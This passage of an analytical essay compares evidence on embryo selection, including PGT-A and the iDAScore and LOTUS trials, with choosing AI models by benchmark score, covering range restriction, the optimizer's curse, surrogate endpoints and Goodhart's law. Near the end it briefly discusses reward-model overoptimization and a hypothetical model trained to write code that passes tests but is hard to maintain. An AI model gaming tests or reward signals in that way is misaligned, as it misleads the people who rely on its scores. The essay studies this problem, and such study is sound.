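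Segmental results, where only part of a chromosome is missing or duplicated, predict failure better than mosaic results but much less well than uniform aneuploidy. Poli and colleagues found that, on average, about 30% of segmental errors reappear in a second biopsy of the same embryo. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Study reveals implantation and live birth rates for segmental aneuploid embryos* (2025) reports a blinded study led by Stephanie Willson, in which 27.3% of 176 embryos with a segmental error became babies, compared with 60.0% of embryos without one. Many patients would accept a 27% chance if they had no other embryo.

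A clinic's rate of false rejection therefore depends heavily on whether it discards mosaic embryos. A clinic that discards only uniformly aneuploid embryos will lose very few potential births. The clinics in STAR and the largest Chinese trial discarded mosaic embryos too, a policy that throws away many embryos about as good as the ones kept.

### How often a normal result leads to a birth

An aneuploid result is a strong prediction of failure, but a euploid result is a much weaker prediction of success. Scriven (2017), in *Towards a better understanding of preimplantation genetic screening for aneuploidy*, estimated both by simulating IVF treatment for 1,000 imaginary women under 40. The chances of pregnancy and miscarriage came from the 2012 non-selection study. Scriven first let the women have their embryos transferred in random order while the computer noted what the test would have shown:

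| Test result | Embryos transferred | Births | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aneuploid | 683 | 33 | 95.2% (failure) |
| Euploid | 1,521 | 615 | 40.4% (birth) |

The percentages in the last column are the test's positive and negative predictive values. "Positive" here means that the test found a problem.

Embryos that pass the test can still fail, because they need more than the right number of chromosomes. Six in ten euploid embryos failed in the simulation, and 35% failed in the study by Tiegs and colleagues.

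### Ranking and discarding

Even a perfectly accurate test would add few births, because it leaves every embryo exactly as it was. Suppose a patient has *n* embryos and will have them transferred one at a time until she has a baby or runs out. If embryo 1 has a chance $p_1$ of becoming a baby, embryo 2 a chance $p_2$ and so on, and each transfer succeeds or fails independently, her total chance is

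$$1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)\cdots(1 - p_n)$$

The product is the chance that every embryo fails. It is the same whatever the order of the terms, so transferring the embryos in a better order can bring a baby sooner but can't make one more likely. If the clinic discards an embryo that had any chance of becoming a baby, the product loses a term and the total chance of a baby falls.

To illustrate the size of these effects, suppose a patient has three embryos, each 70% likely to be euploid. A euploid embryo has a 50% chance of becoming a baby, and an aneuploid one has none. Without testing, each transfer succeeds 35% of the time (0.7 × 0.5), so her chance of at least one baby from all three is $1 - 0.65^3$, or 72.5%.

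A perfect test would let the clinic start with a euploid embryo whenever the patient has one, which is 97.3% of the time. Her first transfer would succeed 48.7% of the time, but her total chance of a birth would still be 72.5%, because the discarded embryos could not have produced one.

If the test also rejects 10% of euploid embryos by mistake, each embryo has only a 31.5% chance of passing and becoming a baby (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5), and the chance of at least one baby from the three embryos falls to $1 - 0.685^3$, or 67.9%. The clinic can avoid that loss by using the test only to rank the embryos and transferring the rejected ones last.

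| Policy | First transfer succeeds | Baby from all usable embryos | Average transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 35.0% | 72.5% | 2.07 |
| Perfect test, discard rejected embryos | 48.7% | 72.5% | 1.45 |
| Test that wrongly rejects 10% of euploid embryos, discard | 47.5% | 67.9% | 1.36 |
| The same flawed test, rank only | 47.9% | 72.5% | 1.85 |

A clinic that advertised the flawed test could truthfully say that it raises success at the first transfer from 35% to 47.5%, even though its patients would end up with fewer babies than without the test.

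Ranking has its own drawback. A patient whose good embryos have failed must either transfer embryos that the test marked as abnormal, and risk miscarriage, or give them up. Scriven notes that some women may find this unattractive.

Scriven's virtual trial shows the same pattern with more realistic numbers. The 1,000 women had between none and 14 usable embryos each, 6% of frozen embryos did not survive thawing, and a few aneuploid results were wrong. The births below are running totals:

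| Policy | Births after first transfer | Births after four transfers | Births after all embryos | Miscarriages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 244 | 594 | 648 | 56 |
| Discard embryos with an aneuploid result | 335 | 617 | 633 | 37 |
| Transfer them last | 336 | 632 | 648 | 46 |
| Ideal test | 652 | 652 | 652 | 0 |

The ideal test in the last row always picks an embryo that will become a baby, if the woman has one. Even this test, which no real test comes close to matching, adds only four births per thousand women. It adds them because the right embryo is transferred fresh, before freezing and thawing can destroy it.

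In the simulation, discarding embryos reduces births by 15 per thousand women. Scriven calculates that a trial would need more than 12,000 women to detect a difference that small, about ten times as many as in the largest trial so far. The real trials are therefore too small to show whether PGT-A slightly lowers the number of births.

These results depend on Scriven's inputs. The miscarriage rates are based on only five losses in total, so the drop from 56 to 37 is very uncertain. The birth rate for embryos with an aneuploid result, about 4%, comes from the 2012 study and is higher than later studies found. With a lower rate, discarding these embryos would lose fewer than 15 births, but the total would still rise by no more than the handful that the ideal test adds.

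### Damage from the biopsy

The arithmetic so far assumes that taking cells does no harm. Scott, Upham and colleagues (2013) tested this assumption in *Cleavage-stage biopsy significantly impairs human embryonic implantation potential*. They chose the two best embryos from each patient, picked one at random for biopsy, and transferred both together. If one baby was born, they compared its DNA with the biopsied cells to see which embryo it came from. Both embryos had the same mother and entered the same womb on the same day, so a consistent difference between biopsied and unbiopsied embryos would have to come from the biopsy or from chance.

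Of the embryos biopsied on day 3, 30% became babies, compared with 50% of those not biopsied. In 13 pairs only one embryo became a baby, and in 11 of those pairs it was the unbiopsied one. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because both embryologists were senior and their programme had done more than 10,000 of these biopsies. Poli and colleagues estimate that a biopsy removes 12 to 25% of the embryo on day 3, but only 5 to 8% at the blastocyst stage.

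Damage on that scale would outweigh any benefit from choosing well. If the biopsy in the invented example cut a euploid embryo's chance from 50% to 30%, even a perfect test would leave the patient with a 29% chance at the first transfer and 51% overall, compared with 35% and 72.5% without testing. This explains much of why women in the 2007 trial of the old procedure had fewer babies with testing.

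The results for blastocysts were much better, with 51% of the biopsied embryos and 54% of the others becoming babies. Tiegs and colleagues also found no sign of harm when they compared their biopsied embryos with unbiopsied embryos from an age-matched group (47.9% against 45.8%), although they did not assign patients to the groups at random.

Biopsy could still do a small amount of harm. Only 16 of the 67 blastocyst pairs produced exactly one baby, nine from the untouched embryo and seven from the biopsied one, and 16 is too few to detect a loss of a few percentage points. If biopsy lowered a euploid embryo's chance of birth in the invented example from 54% to 51%, the total with a perfect test would drop by about two and a half points.

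### Is there any point in choosing embryos?

Gleicher, Gayete-Lafuente and colleagues (2025), in *Why the hypothesis of embryo selection in IVF/ICSI must finally be reconsidered*, use this arithmetic to criticize the whole field. They argue that once a doctor has collected the eggs, the embryos have a fixed total chance of producing a baby, which the laboratory can reduce but hardly improve. They call embryo selection beyond basic grading under the microscope "an unproven hypothesis". The only benefit they accept is a slightly shorter wait, and only for patients with many embryos. They want researchers to work on getting better eggs instead.

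They have two further arguments against PGT-A. First, the embryo may rid itself of aneuploid cells after the biopsy, mainly in the part that forms the baby, so a biopsy of the outer layer may give a false alarm. Second, embryos from one patient resemble each other more than they resemble other patients' embryos, so there is little difference to select on.

The argument about a fixed total is sound, and results from the trials that followed patients through several transfers are mostly consistent with it. The claims about false alarms are too strong. Gleicher and colleagues say that clinics have probably discarded hundreds of thousands of embryos with a decent chance of producing a baby. That could be true of mosaic and segmental embryos, or of embryos rejected by the old day-3 test. But if uniformly aneuploid embryos often corrected themselves, blind transfers of 353 embryos would have produced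 many more than seven babies.

Leigh and colleagues add that some well-known reports of babies from "abnormal" embryos mix different kinds of result. Of the five births in one study of 32 transfers, three came from embryos with a mosaic result, one from an embryo with a segmental error and one from an embryo with an unusual chromosome structure.

The argument about similar embryos also doesn't apply well to chromosomes. A patient's age affects all her embryos, but one embryo can have almost no chance of success while another has a better than even chance.

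Defenders of testing reply that patients care about more than the total number of babies. The letter *Response to paying more for no better outcome* calls miscarriage "an experience and outcome that cannot be ignored". Leigh and colleagues make the same point about failed transfers and very early losses, which many analyses leave out.

Scriven's simulation roughly estimates how many women benefit in this way. When the clinic discarded embryos with an aneuploid result, 19 women in a thousand avoided a miscarriage and 414 finished treatment sooner, typically by three months. Testing cost £2,965 per woman at British prices at the time. Net of savings on transfers, this was about £81,000 for each miscarriage avoided. Most of the benefit is therefore saved time, which matters most to a woman who will need another egg collection and whose eggs are ageing.

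Patients may also stop before they have used all their embryos, which is the strongest reason to think that testing could bring some of them a baby they wouldn't otherwise have. In the 2007 trial, about a third of the women in each group discontinued treatment, according to NEJM Clinician. If the patient in the invented example will stop after two failed transfers, her chance of a baby is 57.8% without testing and 64.7% with the flawed test used to discard embryos. In Scriven's simulation, testing also produces more births after four transfers (617 against 594), and fewer only once the women have used every embryo.

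Scriven treats early stopping as a bias in favour of testing, since 102 of the untested women still had embryos to transfer at that point, compared with 22 of the tested women. This is right for a trial that ends too soon, but a woman who can't face or afford another transfer gets no benefit from her remaining frozen embryos, so testing's early advantage is real for her.

A good test is therefore most useful when the chooser gets only one or two attempts. A company that picks one AI model and keeps it for a year is more like that chooser than like a patient who can try every embryo.

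## Randomised trials of software that picks embryos

Clinics can also choose between embryos without taking cells from them, using software that scores photographs or film. Several of these AI systems did well when developers tested them on past cases, and researchers then ran randomised trials to find out whether patients do better when clinics choose embryos by these scores. These trials are more relevant to choosing AI models by benchmark score than the PGT-A trials are, because they test AI systems that had already done well in tests.

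### Training and testing on past embryos

The best-studied system is iDAScore, made by the incubator company Vitrolife. Vitrolife's incubators photograph each embryo every 10 to 30 minutes, producing a time-lapse film of its first days. *Development and validation of deep learning based embryo selection across multiple days* (Lassen, Kragh and colleagues, 2023) describes version 2, which the researchers developed using films of 181,428 embryos from 22 clinics. They knew which of the 33,687 transferred embryos had led to a fetal heartbeat. Embryologists had discarded the other 147,741, for example because the embryos had stopped growing. The researchers trained a neural network to give high scores to embryos that led to a heartbeat and low scores to the rest, then tested it on the 15% of embryos kept out of training.

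Such software is usually judged by its AUC (area under the curve), which is how often it scores a successful embryo above an unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On transferred embryos, iDAScore version 2 had an AUC of 0.67 on day 2, 0.62 on day 3 and 0.71 from day 5.

If the discarded embryos also count as failures, the day-5 figure rises to 0.95. That test is much easier, because an embryologist had already rejected most of the failures. A clinic needs help choosing between embryos that all look usable, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

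Other impressive results come from scoring software against an embryologist's opinion. Wygocki, Gilewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the concordance between AI-based and conventional embryo selection*, describe a well-known model that predicted the embryologist's grade with an AUC of 0.98. When its developers tested it on predicting pregnancy, it was right 51.85% of the time, about the same as a coin flip.

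| System | What counted as correct | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORK, time-lapse images | Embryo quality grade | AUC 0.98 | Dirican |
| Bormann and colleagues' network | High-quality blastocyst | 90% correct | Dirican |
| iDAScore 2, from day 5 | Heartbeat, with discarded embryos as failures | AUC 0.95 | Lassen and colleagues |
| iDAScore 2, from day 5 | Heartbeat, transferred embryos only | AUC 0.71 | Lassen and colleagues |
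| EMBRYOAID, single photographs | Pregnancy or live birth | 70.1% of pairs correct | Wygocki and colleagues |

The software also looked very good in comparisons with embryologists. *Embryo selection through artificial intelligence versus embryologists* (Salih et al., 2023) reviewed the field and found that software outperformed embryologists in every study. For predicting pregnancy from images and patient details together, it reported an accuracy of 81.5% for software and 51% for embryologists.

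That 30-point gap probably overstates the difference in skill. Wygocki and colleagues point out that one comparison used an arbitrary cut-off to turn embryologists' grades into yes-or-no predictions, and another had them rate embryos singly, which is harder than picking the better of two. In their own study, the software and 20 embryologists compared 1,681 pairs of embryos, each with one success and one failure. The software picked the successful embryo 70.1% of the time, the average embryologist 67.6%, and a majority vote of the embryologists 69.5%. The software led the average embryologist by only 2.5 points, even though the company that makes it ran the study.

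The pairs test probably still favours the software. Embryologists had already chosen all these embryos for transfer, so the test included few that look clearly worse to an embryologist. The two embryos in each pair also came from the same clinic but from different women, and no clinic has to choose between two women's embryos. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Embryo Selection* warns that measures such as AUC "do not necessarily reflect the true clinical value" of a model.

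In the data of Lassen and colleagues, one clinic routinely used PGT-A and transferred only euploid embryos, and the software's AUC there from day 5 was only 0.52. The software could still separate that clinic's euploid embryos from its aneuploid ones fairly well (0.68). It seems to have partly learned to recognise aneuploidy, which is little use to a clinic that has already tested for it.

### The iDAScore trial

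*Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of version 1 of iDAScore in 1,066 women at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. The women were under 42 and had at least two early blastocysts on day 5. An embryologist first picked an embryo by a fixed grading scheme and recorded the choice. A computer then randomly assigned each woman to receive either that embryo or the one with the highest iDAScore. The main outcome was a pregnancy with a heartbeat after the first transfer, which the developers had trained the software to predict.

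The pregnancy rate was 46.5% with the software (248 of 533 women) and 48.2% with the embryologist (257 of 533). The confidence interval for the difference ran from 7.7 percentage points worse with the software to 4.3 points better. The trial failed to show non-inferiority because this interval included losses larger than the researchers' five-point margin. The live birth rate was 39.8% with the software and 43.5% with the embryologist, with an interval from 9.9 points worse to 2.2 points better. These results do not establish that the software is worse than an embryologist. The software was about ten times faster, taking 21 seconds per patient against 208 in a timing exercise with 38 patients.

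Venetis (2024), in *Can AI pick IVF embryos as well as a human?*, recalls that the retrospective results had suggested the software might outperform a human expert. The researchers planned the trial on that assumption. They expected the software to raise the pregnancy rate by at least five points, and the standard formula for the number of women needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 1.28)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(d + m)^2}$$

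Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the expected pregnancy rates, $d$ is the expected gain and $m$ is the margin. With rates of 35.4% and 40.4%, the formula gives the 494 women per group in the researchers' plan.

Venetis blames the failure on higher success rates than expected, which "changed the statistics" and meant that the trial would have needed almost 8,000 patients. But using success rates of 48.2% and 53.2% in the formula raises the requirement to only about 524 patients per group, and the trial had 533. The requirement reaches thousands because the new calculation replaces the expected five-point gain with the 1.7-point loss seen in the trial. The trial was too small mainly because the retrospective results had led the researchers to expect too large a gain.

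The results for frozen embryos were also a surprise, because earlier retrospective studies had found that iDAScore ranked thawed embryos well. In the trial, among women whose embryos the clinic had frozen before any transfer, the pregnancy rate was 49.5% with the software and 61.3% with the embryologist. With fresh embryos, the software was slightly ahead. Illingworth and colleagues say the frozen-embryo result could be due to chance, and the 61.3% looks unusually high. Vitrolife paid for the trial and its employees helped design it, so bias against the product can't explain the result.

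### How agreement dilutes a difference

The software and the embryologist often wanted the same embryo. Among 523 women in the software group, they agreed in 344 cases (65.8%). These women would have received the same embryo in either group, so the method of choosing could not have affected them. If *a* is the share of women for whom the two picks agree, then

$$\text{difference between groups} = (1 - a) \times \text{difference where the picks disagree}$$

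With *a* at 0.658, the software and the embryologist chose different embryos for only 34.2% of the women, and only those women could contribute to a difference in results. To raise the overall pregnancy rate by five points, the software's picks would need a pregnancy rate 14.6 points higher than the embryologist's among those women (5 ÷ 0.342). That would be a very large difference between two embryos that both look usable.

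The same division turns the observed loss of 1.7 points into a loss of about five points among the women with different picks, with a confidence interval from roughly 23 points worse to 13 points better. When the software and an embryologist disagree, the software's choice could therefore be considerably better or worse without the trial detecting it.

Illingworth and colleagues report pregnancy rates of 48.3% when iDAScore and the embryologist picked the same embryo, and 44.7% when they differed and the woman received iDAScore's choice. These figures describe different groups of women, so they do not compare iDAScore with the embryologist. That comparison requires the pregnancy rate from the embryologist's choices in control patients for whom iDAScore would have picked a different embryo. The rate is unknown because the researchers did not run iDAScore in the control group.

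Embryologists and AI often agree in other studies too. EMJ's *AI in Embryology Expanding Beyond Embryo Selection* (2026) describes a study of more than 10,500 blastocysts in which 70.7% had both a good grade from the embryologist and a high AI score. Embryos with a good grade but a low AI score still led to pregnancy 42.8% of the time, similar to the clinic's overall rate. A clinic that discarded those embryos because of their AI score would miss out on many pregnancies.

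### LOTUS and the choice of margin

A second trial, LOTUS, tested Embryo Predict, which scores a single photograph of an embryo together with facts such as the patient's age. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* (Chang, 2026) reports that LOTUS, unlike the iDAScore trial, met its non-inferiority target, but lists it as a conference report awaiting peer review. *Evaluation of the Effect on Ongoing Pregnancy Rate of Using Artificial Intelligence* (Barash, Miller and colleagues, 2024) appears to present interim results from the same trial.

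FDA (2026), the American regulator's clearance of the software for sale, gives the fullest account of the trial and includes a summary from the maker, Alife Health. Seven American clinics enrolled 444 women. The main analysis covered the 283 who had at least two embryos to choose from, or at least two euploid ones if they had used PGT-A. The pregnancy rate was 72.9% with the software (97 of 133) and 68.0% without it (102 of 150). The confidence interval for the difference ran from 5.7 percentage points lower with the software to 15.6 points higher.

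LOTUS passed because it allowed a loss of up to ten points. It would have failed with the iDAScore trial's five-point margin, and the iDAScore trial would have passed with a ten-point margin. Chang sensibly concludes that clinics should judge each product separately, but these trials are not evidence that one product is better than the other, because their confidence intervals overlap over most of their length.

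Embryologists in LOTUS could also overrule the software, so the trial tested a somewhat different policy from always following it. They overruled it for 25 of the 133 women, and about three quarters of those 25 became pregnant, but that is too few cases to tell whether overruling helped. *Evaluation of the Clinical Efficacy and Trust in AI-Assisted Embryo Ranking* reports a 90-question test in which embryologists picked the embryo that led to pregnancy 38% of the time on their own and 50% of the time with the software's advice. The software alone picked it 66% of the time. If that pattern holds in clinics, a trial in which the software only advises could understate how well it would choose by itself.

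The score still predicted pregnancy during LOTUS, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.73. But part of that AUC comes from differences in age between women, which affect the chance of pregnancy but can't help in choosing among one woman's embryos. According to the clearance summary, the data do not support a claim of improved pregnancy rates.

The maker's retrospective study shows the same problem. Its researchers assembled 1,257 imaginary patients from 438 real embryos with known outcomes, grouping embryos from women of similar age. The software's choices had a pregnancy rate of 62.3% and the embryologists' choices 61.0%. The rate among all 438 embryos was 62.6%, so picking at random might have done just as well. That inference is rough because some embryos may have appeared in more imaginary patients than others.

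### A trial of time-lapse imaging

If film contains useful information that embryologists miss, giving them measurements from it should help even without deep learning. Bhide, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical effectiveness and safety of time-lapse imaging systems for embryo incubation*, tested this in 1,575 participants at seven centres in the UK and Hong Kong. One group's embryos grew in time-lapse incubators, and embryologists chose among them by the timing of cell divisions as well as appearance. The second group's embryos grew in the same incubators, but embryologists chose by appearance alone. The third group's embryos grew in ordinary incubators and were also chosen by appearance alone.

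After the first transfer, the live-birth rate was 33.7% in the time-lapse group, 36.6% in the group that used the same incubators but chose embryos without the extra information, and 33.0% in ordinary care. The time-lapse group's rate was 0.7 points above ordinary care's, but the data are compatible with anything from about six points worse to seven points better. The two groups with time-lapse incubators differed only in how embryologists chose, and the slightly lower rate in the group that used the extra information is well within chance. Still, the result doesn't support charging patients for the film as a better way to choose. Illingworth and colleagues mention two other randomised trials of scoring algorithms, neither of which found a difference in continuing pregnancies.

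### Better than whom?

None of these trials included a group whose embryos were picked at random. They compared the software with trained embryologists, who use much of the same visual information, and Illingworth and colleagues note that iDAScore correlates strongly with embryologists' grades. The trials therefore measure how selection with the score compares with an expert's choice. A score could be much better than picking at random and still show no benefit in these trials. It could also help a clinic with inexperienced staff, although these trials did not test that.

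The trial results are a good reason to doubt that a higher score on past data will lead to a better outcome when a knowledgeable person is already choosing. They are much weaker evidence about a buyer who is choosing between AI models and knows only their benchmark scores.

Ranking embryos can't increase the number of births if a patient eventually uses all of them. At most, it can help her get pregnant sooner, but the iDAScore trial did not measure time to pregnancy.

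### Trials that take longer than the software lasts

ASRM wants developers to test AI models in real use, preferably in a randomised trial. Venetis, who has run one, doubts that such trials are the best way to study technology that changes so fast. The iDAScore trial recruited from January 2020 to September 2022 and used version 1 throughout. By the time the results came out in August 2024, Vitrolife's researchers had published version 2. An earlier trial, registered in 2015 and published in 2023, tested software that judged embryos on day 3, although most clinics now wait for the blastocyst stage.

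How much this matters depends on how much the software has changed. Lassen and colleagues tested both versions of iDAScore on the same day-5 embryos and found an AUC of 0.67 for version 1 and 0.69 for version 2. The real improvement may be somewhat larger, because some of those embryos had been in version 1's training data. Still, ranking two more pairs in every hundred correctly is unlikely to turn the trial's result into a large benefit.

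A trial would need fewer patients if clinics scored every woman's embryos but randomised only the women for whom the software and the embryologist disagree. This removes the dilution from women who would receive the same embryo either way. The number to randomise is proportional to the square of the share of women for whom the two disagree, so the 7,800 women that Illingworth and colleagues estimate for a conclusive trial would become about 900, found by screening about 2,700. At the iDAScore trial's recruitment pace, that would take almost seven years, compared with about twenty for the standard design, so even this design would need many more clinics to finish before the software was out of date.

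## The mathematics of choosing by a proxy

iDAScore ranked past embryos well, yet the trial found no benefit for patients when clinics followed its choices instead of an embryologist's. A short formula shows how that can happen, and why a similar score could still be worth a good deal to a company that has nothing else to go on.

### The gain from picking the top scorer

Suppose a company picks the highest scorer among *n* AI models. Let $S$ be a model's benchmark score, counted in standard deviations above or below the average model, and let $Y$ be the outcome, such as how much working software a team ships with it. The outcome has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and its correlation with the score is $\rho$. If score and outcome are jointly normal, both follow bell curves, and the outcome rises with the score along a straight line with even scatter around it:

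$$Y = \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,S + \varepsilon$$

The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the part of the outcome that the score does not predict. It averages zero at every score, so picking by score doesn't change it on average. The top scorer's expected advantage over a model picked at random is therefore

$$E[Y_{\text{top}}] - \mu = \rho\,\sigma\,m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of *n* independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last two columns below give the gain in standard deviations of the outcome.

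| Candidates | Expected maximum | Gain if the correlation is 0.8 | Gain if it is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 0.75 |

With ten candidates and a correlation of 0.8, the company can expect a model at about the 89th percentile. With a correlation of 0.3, it can still expect one at about the 68th. The expected gain is proportional to the correlation, not to its square, so choosing by a proxy with a correlation of 0.3 gives 30% of the gain from choosing by a perfect one. People often dismiss a correlation of 0.3 because it explains only 9% of the variation in the outcome (0.3 squared), but that percentage doesn't measure the gain from selection.

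The gain also depends on $\sigma$. If all ten models would do the job about equally well, even a perfect benchmark can't help much.

A random pick is often the wrong comparison, since most choosers already have some method. If the old method has correlation $\rho_{\text{old}}$ with the outcome, and using the new score costs $c$ in the same units, the net gain from switching is

$$(\rho_{\text{new}} - \rho_{\text{old}})\,\sigma\,m_n - c$$

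Suppose a company's engineers usually try each model for an afternoon, and their impressions have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. If the company drops those trials and picks from a leaderboard with a correlation of 0.3, it loses about 0.31 standard deviations. A weak proxy helps when obtaining it has no downside and it replaces nothing better. Looking up published benchmark scores has almost no downside. Day-3 biopsy had a serious one, because removing the cell harmed the embryo. iDAScore failed the second condition because it replaced a trained embryologist.

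### Why a score predicts less among finalists

Few buyers choose from all the models in existence. They compare a handful of leading ones, whose scores are close together, and a correlation measured across all models is too high for that comparison. If the finalists' scores have a fraction $u$ of the full spread, the correlation among them is

$$\rho' = \frac{\rho\,u}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2 + \rho^2 u^2}}$$

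Statisticians call this range restriction. With a correlation of 0.8 across all models and finalists whose scores have three tenths of the full spread, the correlation among finalists is

$$\rho' = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.09}} \approx 0.37$$

The score predicts outcomes with the same typical error as before, but the finalists differ much less in their predicted outcomes. If score and outcome are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the chance that the higher scorer of a pair also has the better outcome is $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. That is about 80% for two models picked from the whole field and, as an approximation, 62% for two finalists.

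A low correlation among finalists is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark is useless. On a bell curve, the top 1% of models have about three tenths of the full spread in scores. Their average score is 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so with a correlation of 0.8 their average outcome is 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the top scorer among five such finalists adds only about 0.28 standard deviations. Nearly all of the benchmark's benefit comes from producing the shortlist, so a buyer loses little by then picking the cheapest finalist or the one the staff prefer.

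iDAScore, too, was much worse at ranking the embryos that embryologists had thought good enough to transfer than at ranking all of them. AI models released close together can be just as hard to separate. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, gives the example of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in the same week of February 2026. The differences in their headline scores were tiny and did not settle which one to use, and people told the two apart by working with them.

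Scores can also bunch together because the benchmark is too easy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1, two years later, scored 90.2%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, no model can legitimately score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A harder exam would spread the scores out again, unless the models really are equally good.

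### What a score adds to what the buyer knows

A score can have high predictive validity and still be redundant. Incremental validity depends on how much the score overlaps with the information the buyer already has. If the buyer's own pilot has correlation $r_1$ with the outcome, the benchmark has correlation $r_2$, and the two have correlation $r_{12}$ with each other, then the best weighted combination of both has correlation $R$ with the outcome:

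$$R^2 = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2\,r_1 r_2 r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

Suppose a pilot has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome a buyer cares about, and a benchmark has a correlation of 0.5. With ten candidates, choosing by the benchmark alone would gain the buyer 0.77 standard deviations. If the benchmark's correlation with the pilot is 0.7, the two combined have a correlation of only 0.61 with the outcome, and adding the benchmark to the pilot gains less than 0.02 standard deviations. If its correlation with the pilot is 0.2, the combined correlation is 0.71, and adding the benchmark gains about 0.18. A buyer who has already tested models on its own code should therefore look for a benchmark that measures something else, such as security, even if another coding benchmark predicts the outcome better on its own.

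### Why the winner's score is too high

James Smith and Robert Winkler described a further problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each one with an independent error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of one. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the three estimates will average 0.85. Anyone who trusts the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, because the option that gets it tends to be one whose error was positive.

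The gain formula shows the same effect. The top scorer among ten models scores 1.54 standard deviations above average, but its outcome should be only 1.23 above average if the correlation is 0.8, and 0.46 if it is 0.3. The top scorer can still be the best choice, but it is a mistake to plan for an outcome as far above average as its score.

Developers tend to overstate a model's accuracy when they test many versions and publish the best score. For example, twenty versions might each have a true accuracy of 87%. On a 1,000-question benchmark, each score has a chance error of about one percentage point. If those errors are independent, the highest of the twenty scores will average about 89%. Retesting the winner on fresh questions and publishing that score removes the bias.

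Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate toward the average, with the least reliable ones pulled furthest. This can change which option comes first. Suppose good models typically score around 80% on a task, with a standard deviation of five points. Model A gets 23 of 25 questions right (92%), and model B gets 890 of 1,000 (89%). The standard error is about 5.4 points for the small test and about 1 point for the large one. Pulling each score toward 80% according to its reliability gives roughly 85.5% for A and 88.7% for B, so B is the better choice despite its lower score.

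### When a better proxy means a worse outcome

So far the candidates have been fixed, and a buyer choosing among finished models needs only a correlation between score and outcome. A developer who uses scores to decide how to change a model needs to know whether a change that raises the score also improves the outcome. Medical researchers face the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measures used in a trial in place of the outcome patients care about.

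After a heart attack, people whose hearts produce many extra, badly timed beats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore gave these patients drugs to suppress the extra beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Its researchers first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats had been suppressed to a drug or a placebo, so the treatment had already succeeded on the proxy. In the full results for encainide and flecainide, published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on a drug had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

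Ross Prentice had set out in 1989 what a surrogate would need to avoid such a result. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must also capture the treatment's whole effect. With $Z$ for the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate and $Y$ for the outcome, the second condition is

$$P(Y \mid S, Z) = P(Y \mid S)$$

Once we know a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient received should not change our forecast of the outcome. Two patients with equally few extra beats should have the same risk of dying even if only one takes the drug, but in CAST their risks differed.

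In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), Thomas Fleming and David DeMets explained how a good predictor can fail this condition. The surrogate may be a by-product of the disease that plays no part in causing the outcome. The disease may cause damage through several mechanisms, while the treatment blocks only one. Or the treatment may cause harm through a separate mechanism, as in CAST, where the drugs could provoke fatal heart rhythms.

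A simple linear model shows how the harm can win. If treatment improves the surrogate by $a$, each unit of that improvement is worth $b$, and the treatment also affects the outcome directly by $d$, then

$$\text{total effect} = ab + d$$

The product $ab$ can be positive while the total is negative. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Suppose that suppressing extra beats prevented two deaths per hundred patients and the drugs' other effects caused seven. The drugs would then cause a net five deaths per hundred, about what CAST found, although the trial can't show the actual size of either effect.

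The equivalent in AI would be a training method that raises a model's score on a coding benchmark and makes it somewhat better at coding, but also teaches it to write code that passes the tests and is hard to maintain. The benchmark would measure only the improvement. Even if higher scores from one training method go with better real outcomes, higher scores from the next may not, just as a surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another with different side effects.

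### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. People now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to any measure that becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms that the law covers.

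They call the mildest one regressional. A high score partly reflects luck or irrelevant traits, so selecting for the score selects for those too. This is the optimizer's curse again. The winner tends to do worse than its score suggests, but that doesn't make it a bad choice.

In the extremal variant, the relation between score and outcome changes beyond the range of scores where anyone measured it. The gain formula can't describe this because it assumes the relation is linear at every score. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton demonstrated the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated one AI model's ratings of answers as the truth, trained a second model to imitate those ratings, and then optimised a language model's answers to get high ratings from the second model. The first model's ratings of those answers rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

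CAST fits the causal variant, in which someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't produce the expected change in the outcome. The adversarial variant requires another party with its own aims, such as a developer that knows which benchmark buyers look at and trains on similar questions. Embryos can't adapt to the test, so clinics mostly have to worry about the regressional variant. Someone buying an AI model may face all four, and the causal and adversarial variants grow worse as more buyers rely on the same score.

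### The dispute over perplexity

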